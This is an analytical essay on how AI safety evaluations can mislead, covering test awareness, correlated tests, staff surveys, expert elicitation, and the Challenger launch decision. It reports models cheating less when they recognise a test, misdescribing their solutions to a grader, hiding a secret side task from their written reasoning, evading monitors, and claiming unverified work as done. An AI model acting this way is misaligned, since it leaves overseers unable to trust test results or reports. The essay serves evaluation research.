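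Reading the transcripts usually exposes such problems, but an evaluator can misread them, as peralice found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating. The model's explanations suggested that the grader was wrong, but a closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and the grader was right. Evaluators are generally good at spotting broken tests, but here they would have needed to check the model's explanations against its code.

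### Models that behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes a good result hard to interpret, because the model may act differently when it believes the situation is real.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI and judgment, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. But in 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that recognising an artificial scenario did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. When the model took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, it acted unethically more often. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that behaviour outside the test will always be somewhat worse.

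Evaluators can vary the signs that a task is a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In peralice's experiment, models did a task that gave them an easy chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These figures are tentative because the experiment covered one task and took a couple of days. If they are right, a test that Fable 5.2 identified as a test would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating.

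Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside Opus 4.6 that differ between tests and ordinary conversations, and weakened them. One of these changes moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions. In staged scenarios about blackmail and sabotage, bad behaviour stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, which is some evidence that the model was not hiding its knowledge on those questions.

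The increase may mean that Opus 4.6 behaves worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how the model recognises harmful requests. If so, it would also be suspicious of real ones, and the experiment removed a useful defence.

Some evaluators count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, but this count is a poor guide to how often the model suspects it. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found very high rates of unspoken test awareness in the model's internal activity, and they remained fairly high even after the intervention. The company also had another model read 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases, but Anthropic admits that subtle sandbagging could easily escape this check.

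Anthropic argues in part that a model with a hidden aim would sometimes reveal it in its written reasoning. That argument is getting weaker. When testers gave models a harmful side task to carry out in secret, Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a rise in awareness in Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, a reviewer using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, found signs that awareness had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The system card does not estimate whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so cheema can't tell how far to trust the results. Anthropic's August Risk Report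 had listed as a limitation that awareness might be more common than the company believed.

### Adding up weak evidence

Every test has flaws, so evaluators run several and hope that the combined results settle the question. This works only if the tests have different flaws, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. Each model takes a test of whether it can do something harmful, so failing is reassuring. Safe models fail 95% of the time, and dangerous ones fail 40% of the time because of a weak scaffold or some other flaw. That makes 855 safe models and 40 dangerous ones that fail. For an evaluator who knows only that a model failed, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to 40 in 895, or about 4.5%.

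This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which gives how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The effect of a failure depends on how much more often safe models fail than dangerous ones. If the flaw were worse and dangerous models failed 80% of the time, a failure would lower the chance only from 10% to 8.6%. In the original example, a success would be more informative than a failure, raising the chance from 10% to 57%.

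If the models that failed the first test take a second one with the same error rates but unrelated flaws, about 812 safe models and 16 dangerous ones will fail again. The chance that any one of them is dangerous therefore falls to 1.9%.

Suppose instead that the second test uses the same weak scaffold. Nearly all of the 40 dangerous models that failed the first test will fail again for the same reason. If 38 of them do, along with 99% of the safe ones, a model that failed both tests still has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, so the second test adds almost no information.

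The error grows with every repetition. An evaluator who ran five such tests and treated them as independent would put the chance of danger at about 0.15%. If each repetition added as little as the second test did, the true figure would be 3.8%, about 25 times higher. The five results would also agree with one another, and Kahneman and Klein say that this kind of evidence makes people too confident.

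An outside opinion can also be partly redundant. Before Mythos 5.1's release, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests itself during 10 business days of access to the model. METR calls the assessment preliminary. It judged the evidence independently, but if Anthropic's scores were misleading, they could easily have misled METR too.

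Evaluators have to estimate the numbers in this calculation. The 10% starting point is a kind of judgment that people make badly. Evaluators can learn something about the 40% by giving the test to a model known to have the ability and counting how often it fails. Even without good numbers, the calculation is a reason to prefer a second test that uses a different scaffold, grader or kind of evidence over another version of the first test.

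### Training until the tests pass

A company that tests snapshots throughout training can also use the results to change the training. Suppose an early snapshot deceives users in a test. The company adjusts the training and tests again, repeating this until a snapshot passes and can be released. Every model it releases will have passed, so passing is no longer much evidence that a model is safe. An unsafe model would also pass if it recognised tests and behaved well in order to be released, or if it had learned to behave well only in situations like the tests. In either case, its system card could look much the same as a safe model's.

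In the invented example, if such training raised a dangerous model's chance of a reassuring result from 40% to 90%, that result would lower the chance of danger from 10% to only 9.5%.

This is mainly a problem for alignment tests. In tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic counts the highest score from any snapshot, so a worrying result from an earlier snapshot still counts even if Anthropic releases a better-behaved one.

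One remedy is to hold some tests back and run them only on the final model. But if the model fails, the company will presumably fix it and test it again, and the held-back tests will have begun to influence training. The company would therefore need to use these tests rarely and keep writing new ones. It could also search for new situations that make the model misbehave, which are harder to memorise than a fixed list. But if it trains the model until the search finds nothing, the search will have influenced training too.

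A model may also know about tests from its training data. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that companies filter out information about specific tests and oversight methods. Cam admits the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and wants to see experiments before making a formal recommendation.

Behaviour that no test was designed to elicit is harder to train against, because the company doesn't know in advance what it will be. Such behaviour affected Anthropic's judgment in September. Mythos 5.1 did better overall than Mythos 5 on the automated behaviour tests, but the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It was less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which are mainly meant to measure hacking ability. Monitoring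 real use also has limits. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

A model can't pass an interpretability check just by behaving well. An early example is the experiment that weakened Opus 4.6's awareness of tests, though much of that awareness remained. Like a held-back test, an interpretability check is most useful if the company has not trained the model to pass it. Together with evidence from real use, such checks are the best reply to the objection, because if they miss a dangerous model, it will probably be for different reasons than a staged test would.

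## Asking staff and outside experts for their judgment

Anthropic reports that none of the 16 participants in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of work on its scaffold and tools. But five of them had first answered that it probably could or already did.

### How five became zero

Anthropic asked its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that people could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

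Several of the five seemed to contradict themselves. For instance, some answers implied that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task, even with human help. Others implied that it barely sped up the respondent's own work. Anthropic contacted all five and says that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Outsiders know about the change only because Anthropic published the first answers along with the final count.

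Checking contradictory answers was sensible, and some of the five had probably misread the question. But people can misread a question in either direction, and Anthropic describes contacting only those who had said yes. A check of this kind can only lower the count. Suppose 5 of 20 employees believe that a model can do the job, and one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the five believers says no and three of the fifteen doubters say yes, so the company counts seven. If it contacts only those seven, it corrects the three mistaken yeses but misses the mistaken no, and ends up with four, which is closer than seven to the true count of five.

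Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it wanted to survey a wider range of staff in future.

The staff's comments may be more useful than the count. Staff said Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some help it sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week of work in under a day. Unlike a yes or no, each of these comments describes something an evaluator can test. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough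 scaffolding. This fits the final count of zero only if they thought such scaffolding was more than three months away.

### METR's objections

Anthropic repeated the survey result in its February Risk Report. METR reviewed that part of the report in the spring, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared privately. The lowest answer that staff could give to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR considers this a significant problem because Anthropic was trying to show that the risk was very low.

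It rates the wording as a smaller problem. The questionnaire, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", opened by telling staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could therefore tell which answer the company expected and which would have consequences.

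METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's exchanges with the five respondents, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and included them in its result of zero out of 16. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. METR said it would be more accurate to report that one participant did not answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR left this objection out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", since the questionnaire had specified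 modest improvements to the scaffold and the report had not.

METR would still have had some doubts if the questions had been better. Its own trial had shown that developers are poor judges of how AI affects their speed. METR was especially sceptical that staff could guess what a model they had hardly used might do with better tools.

METR also thought that Anthropic's question was too narrow. A model could speed up AI research dramatically without fully replacing anyone, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. This could happen even if all sixteen respondents sincerely answered no.

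METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had privately given it some useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR relied largely on its own test results and on the fact that, months after the release, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. Anthropic's executives did not have those months of public use to consider when they made their decision in February. The conclusion seems to have been correct, but the survey was weak evidence for it at the time.

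### What 16 answers can show

METR listed the small sample as a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 17% of its technical staff would say yes. If 17% would have said yes, the chance of picking 16 people who all say no would be 0.83^16, or about 5%. The exact formula for the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/16).

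The table gives the result for different ways of counting the same 16 people. The first three rows are one-sided 95% limits, and the last is an ordinary 95% interval.

| Way of counting | Yes answers | Share of similar staff who might say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final count | 0 of 16 | Up to 17% |
| Leaving out the person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | Up to 18% |
| Counting that person as a yes | 1 of 16 | Up to 26% |
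| The first answers | 5 of 16 | 11% to 59% |

Leaving one person out barely changes the limit, but counting that person as a yes raises it by half. All of these figures understate the uncertainty because Anthropic chose the participants deliberately.

The percentages estimate what share of employees would say yes, not the probability that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The employees could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if none of them had used the experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's score on one test, they might all have underestimated the model. Asking a thousand people would narrow the range of the estimate but wouldn't correct that mistake.

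If a third of the staff say yes, the model could be able to replace a researcher in some teams but not in others, so the result doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that the model can do the job. Anthropic asked people about their own area of work, and said it would expect a model at the threshold to get many yeses from most or all areas. By that standard, even the original 5 of 16 would not have shown that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

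### Later models

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the scaffold. These five were 28% of the sample, close to the 31% who first said yes for Opus 4.6. With so few respondents, the share among all staff could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%.

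Anthropic did not contact anyone this time. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model. It therefore discounted the new answers based on an earlier follow-up that could only have lowered the old ones.

Anthropic concluded that the answers were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the system card*, objected that this was the wrong question. A commenter on the post said the right question is whether the answers are inconsistent with the model being a replacement. They aren't, because 5 yeses out of 18 would be unsurprising whether or not the model was a replacement.

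The answers mattered less than they had in February because Anthropic had raised the threshold. To cross it, a model now had to be able to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from conversations with employees and observation of their work, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the researchers and engineers. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to show to outsiders.

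It also asked staff how much more productive the model made them. For Opus 4.6, their estimates had ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. The mean was higher because a few people gave very large figures. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about four times their productivity without AI. A geometric mean is less affected by very large answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people can interpret that figure in different ways. It might mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee did four hours of work every hour without it. But an employee might have meant only that they wrote four times as much code. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. METR later wrote, in comments Anthropic published with Mythos 5.1, that it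 suspected the staff's original estimates were too high.

In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, employees credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic noted that it had investigated only the positive claims, which could have biased the result. It had followed up the Opus 4.6 survey in the same one-sided way.

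The system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 report no survey on whether the model could replace researchers. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model daily, supported by examples from 886 internal uses. In 41 of them the model stated a guess as fact without checking it, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Anthropic also described four sessions of roughly average value, most of them largely successful. These examples are easier to assess than a general impression, although Anthropic used Claude to find the failures. For Mythos 5.1, it summarised the model's weaknesses without quoting examples. Staff judgment was still the main evidence on whether a model could replace researchers, but outsiders could see less of how Anthropic had collected it than in February.

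### Opinions from outside the company

Anthropic depends on outside specialists for its biology assessments. More than a dozen experts tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, they "generally agreed" that the model made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce ideas beyond the published literature. Anthropic does not say how many disagreed, or whether the experts formed their views before hearing each other's.

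The experts' opinions of Mythos 5 were harder to summarise. In one exercise, pairs of biologists worked with the model for two days, and expert graders estimated that the results represented 40 to 95 working days. The range may be wide because the teams differed or because the graders disagreed, and disagreement among the graders would be a reason to trust the estimate less. Anthropic counted the exercise among its strongest evidence that the model had reached the higher weapons threshold, but eventually decided that the model had not reached it.

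### Asking in rounds

Expert elicitation means using a set procedure to obtain and combine people's judgments. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Organisers put a question to each expert separately, then send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names. The experts can then change their answers, and the organisers repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Because the experts don't know who said what, a senior or talkative member has less influence than in a meeting.

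Dalkey and Helmer first used the method on a Cold War question about how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The seven experts' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. This shows that the method can narrow disagreement, but the final estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, since the less confident members may simply move towards the middle. Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups or the average of people's first answers, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

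The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified form of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. In the version described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert reads the background material, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of the main disagreements. Each expert then makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. The experts don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

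Experts give four numbers for each question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two. An evaluator might put the chance that a model can do some task at 15%, with a range of 5% to 40%, and be 70% sure of the range. The protocol's designers chose this format because people tend to be less overconfident when they set their own range and then rate it than when someone asks them for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%. The format takes a lot of work, though. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, for one scenario about ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

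The IDEA protocol has had at least one small trial on AI risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to build and deploy working malware against a large company. Forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts looked at five hacking tasks from Cybench, with fastest human solve times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve.

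The experts worked in two small groups because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. Colleagues from the same organisation were put in different groups. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The seven who answered every question thought that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

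A year later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges Anthropic gave it, on every attempt. The experts' higher estimate is therefore the relevant one now. It ranges from a moderate increase to well over double the original chance, and it assumes that the criminals can get past the model's safeguards and have already broken into the company's systems.

Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which the discussion step made estimates more accurate. In their own workshop, the experts still disagreed widely, and the organisers excluded two people's answers after learning that they had misunderstood the question. Anthropic also had trouble with misunderstandings in its survey. A five-minute discussion evidently doesn't catch every misreading, so a practice question might help.

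Some researchers have tried replacing the human experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios were moderately correlated with people's and biased upwards. A simulated panel is quick and cheap, which would appeal to a team with a release deadline. But 16 copies of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, so they may add little to the opinion of one.

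### Weighting experts by their record

The organisers of a panel still have to decide how to combine the final answers, and their choice can change the result a lot. If five evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 14%. The median protects the result from one evaluator who misread the question, but it also discounts one who may have seen evidence the others hadn't, such as the model finishing a month-long project. Publishing all five answers with their reasons would let readers see which of these explains the 60% estimate.

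Another approach is to give some experts' judgments more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out a way to do this in 1991, called the classical model. Each expert answers both the questions of interest and "seed" questions, whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the experts. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organisers calculate two scores from the seed questions.

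The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the right answer on one question in ten does well, and one whose ranges miss on six gets a score near zero. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't score well overall by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organisers multiply the two scores, drop anyone whose calibration is below a set minimum, and scale the remaining products to add up to 100%.

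This invented example has ten seed questions and a minimum calibration score of 0.05.

| Expert | Ranges that missed | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate for the real question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 77% | 20% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 23% | 5% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% | 2% |

A simple average of the three estimates is 9%. The weighted average is 0.77 × 20% plus 0.23 × 5%, or about 17%, because the two experts who were sure that the danger was small had often been wrong when they were sure of something else. (The full method combines the experts' whole ranges, but the principle is the same.)

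In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. Weighted answers scored higher than equally weighted ones in 32 of them, on a measure that combines calibration and information. But this comparison favored weighting because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. When Colson and Cooke held some questions back, weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. It did so because it produced narrower ranges, even though equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-back questions. Cooke was testing his own method, but the results reasonably support weighting when there are enough good seed questions.

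AI evaluators would struggle to find suitable questions with known answers for testing experts and weighting their judgments. A company could ask how much a new scaffold had raised the last model's score, or how many of a set of week-long tasks that model had completed, as long as the participants hadn't seen the results. Weights based on their answers should be useful for similar predictions about the next model but, like any record on short-term questions, would be little help with estimates of catastrophic risk.

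The Opus 4.6 survey could supply a seed question. Its three-month deadline passed in May 2026, so Anthropic could compare each respondent's prediction with what its staff had managed to build using the model by then. The comparison would be informative only if somebody had seriously tried to build the replacement.

### A better survey

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how much access each participant had had to the model. With some steps from the IDEA protocol, a new version of the survey might run like this:

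1. Anthropic picks staff at random from each research area and adds a separate group of heavy users. It writes down beforehand which results would support a rule-out.
2. Everyone answers a practice question about an older model, so that the organisers can find and clear up misreadings before the real answers come in.
3. Under a neutral title, Anthropic asks: "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that within three months a small team could equip this model to do all the work of an entry-level researcher in your area?" It defines "all the work" with examples, including unclear tasks that take a week.
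4. Staff answer privately, with a best guess, a range, their confidence in the range and their reasons. Someone with no role in the release holds the names.
5. That person contacts every participant, whatever they answered, and asks each one to describe the threshold in their own words.
6. Groups of about five discuss the anonymous answers, and everyone then gives a second answer in private.
7. Anthropic publishes both sets of answers, including any that are missing.

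A separate question would need to cover METR's other worry, that a model might greatly speed up research without replacing anyone.

Murray and colleagues' workshop took two hours. At that length, the discussion would take about four working days of 16 people's combined time, which is little time to spend on the main evidence behind a release. The follow-up would take longer than it did in February, because the organisers would have to contact 16 people instead of five.

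The answers might also be less convenient. If everyone in February had privately thought there was a 10% chance, Anthropic would have reported the same zero, whereas this survey would have produced a figure too high to call very low. But giving percentages would not make the staff well calibrated, and they can't gain experience from a discussion if nobody in the group has it. Participants should therefore spend some time using the model with the company's best scaffold before they answer.

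## Challenging the draft conclusion under pressure

Once a company has its test results and its experts' opinions, somebody drafts a conclusion. By then there is usually a launch date, and anyone who disagrees has to argue with colleagues who have already written down their reasons. The group can decide to launch even though nobody has shown that launching is safe. There is no public record of such an argument at an AI company as it happened, but there is a very detailed one from NASA.

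### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to seal each joint. The gap they filled widened as the rocket fired, so they had to move into place within a fraction of a second.

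Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, believed cold slowed the rings down. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared this to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Their main evidence was a January 1985 launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C) and a lot of soot got past the primary rings. The forecast for Challenger's launch time was 26°F (−3°C).

On the evening of 27 January, the engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the seals below 53°F. Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes the discussion that followed. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, though he had been trying to get better data since October. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's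 advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He also objected that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had presented the advice not to launch, but he and three other managers now reversed it. When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials who made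 the final launch decision never heard about the argument, and the Commission thought it very unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The managers had also misread the evidence on temperature. They compared only the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The Commission knew what to look for, but NASA and Thiokol already had the flight records. Evaluators who study only the transcripts in which a model misbehaved could miss a pattern in the same way.

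Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. But on the night before Challenger's launch, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund later testified. Nobody could prove this, because damaged seals had always held before. Even a perfect forecast would have been hard to defend, since most of Challenger's seals did hold. The engineers could only show that the launch conditions were far outside anything they had tested. That would have stopped the launch if the managers had still required proof that the seals would work.

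Lund and Boisjoly spoke after the disaster and had reason to emphasise the pressure from NASA. But they had ended up on opposite sides of the decision, and both said the burden of proof had shifted.

The same shift can happen in an AI release. When an evaluator can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has a reason to stop if it requires danger to be ruled out, but not if it requires proof of danger. This may have happened on a smaller scale in the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic asked only the people with worrying answers to explain them.

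### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the disaster as a case of misconduct, because the Commission seemed to have found managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how NASA's own documents changed her mind. She examined three of the most controversial decisions and found that all had followed the rules. For example, Mulloy had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching with the seal problem. Commission members thought he had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review.

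Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a recurring pattern. Engineers discovered unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. After analysing it, they concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier assessments.

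The warnings were easier to see afterwards than at the time. After engineers made a repair, several flights would return without damage. Some damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur, and once damage became frequent, people got used to it. Information was also lost on its way up the organisation. Engineers at the lowest level of NASA's flight review might argue all day over thick packs of charts, but the top level received a two-page, ten-minute summary that left out the doubts and the contradictory data.

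The Presidential Commission also reports that in December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." NASA staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the problem did not come up as an open item in the final review.

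AI companies have the conditions for this kind of drift. Every model has some flaws, most releases pass without disaster, and executives see summaries. Anthropic's worry about approving a series of models that are each only slightly more capable than the last is much the same as Vaughan's. But NASA could recover its boosters and measure the damage, while an AI company may never learn how close a model came to causing harm.

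### Mistake or misconduct

Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation for the launch decision was groupthink, in which people put harmony ahead of criticism. Astronomy magazine reports that social scientists had matched the decision to the symptoms of groupthink, such as overconfidence and self-censorship. This theory fits the silence at the end of the teleconference but not the two hours of open argument before it.

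Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to the argument, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), the philosopher Robert Allinson objects more strongly, arguing that Vaughan's own evidence shows people making choices. NASA's leaders cut safety staff and testing, and they chose Thiokol's booster although its engineering ranked last of four designs. Allinson accepts that the managers may not have broken a rule by keeping the argument from their superiors, but thinks they had a moral duty to report it anyway. He also criticizes NASA's claim that the seals had a safety margin of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. He repeats the point made by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the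 Commission, that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through its beam has no safety margin, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but says she too often treats following the rules as proof of good faith, when people can also use rules as cover. He also notes that she had limited access to what went on inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried before the launch than the documents suggest.

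Vaughan's account seems strongest on the years before the launch, when engineers and managers agreed to keep flying. It also has some support from the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to *System Effects*, the board that investigated found the same pattern, with foam debris in place of damaged seals. Allinson's objection has more force on the last night before the launch, because the managers heard a clear warning and decided not to pass it on. Vaughan points out that, of the fifteen engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Testimony from the other eight might have made the choice look less obvious, but it would not have explained why nobody told the officials in charge.

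The dispute affects what a company should do. If the managers were reckless, it should choose better managers and punish bad ones. If Vaughan is right, careful people can follow every rule and still approve something dangerous, so the company also needs someone to question what it has come to accept. Encouraging staff to speak up is not enough on either view, since Boisjoly and Thompson did speak up. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, similarly criticise programmes that train junior surgeons to question senior ones. The junior surgeons still need letters of recommendation from the people they are supposed to challenge.

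### Imagining that the release has failed

Psychologists have devised several ways to make criticism easier. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, invented one called the premortem. A team about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has already been carried out and was a fiasco, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that this turns criticism into a competition, because people can show they are clever by finding a problem nobody else has thought of.

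Before a release, the organiser might say: "It is June. We have withdrawn the model because a criminal group used it to shut down a hospital. Why didn't we see it coming?" One evaluator might write that the team had tested the filters only in English, and another that nobody had tried the model with a particular hacking tool. The team could check both before the launch.

The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein often cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The study measured how people explained events and how many reasons they gave, not whether those reasons were right. The benefit came from treating the outcome as certain, and placing it in the past made little difference by itself.

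Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full method in 2010 by having 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its weaknesses or its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but a premortem would also lower confidence in a good plan, and the experiment did not show that premortems led to better plans.

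Daniel Kahneman likes the premortem because it takes little effort, but in the same interview he guesses that it will usually lead a team to adjust its plan rather than abandon it. For a release, that could mean a few more tests or a tighter filter. A premortem also doesn't show how likely any of the imagined failures is.

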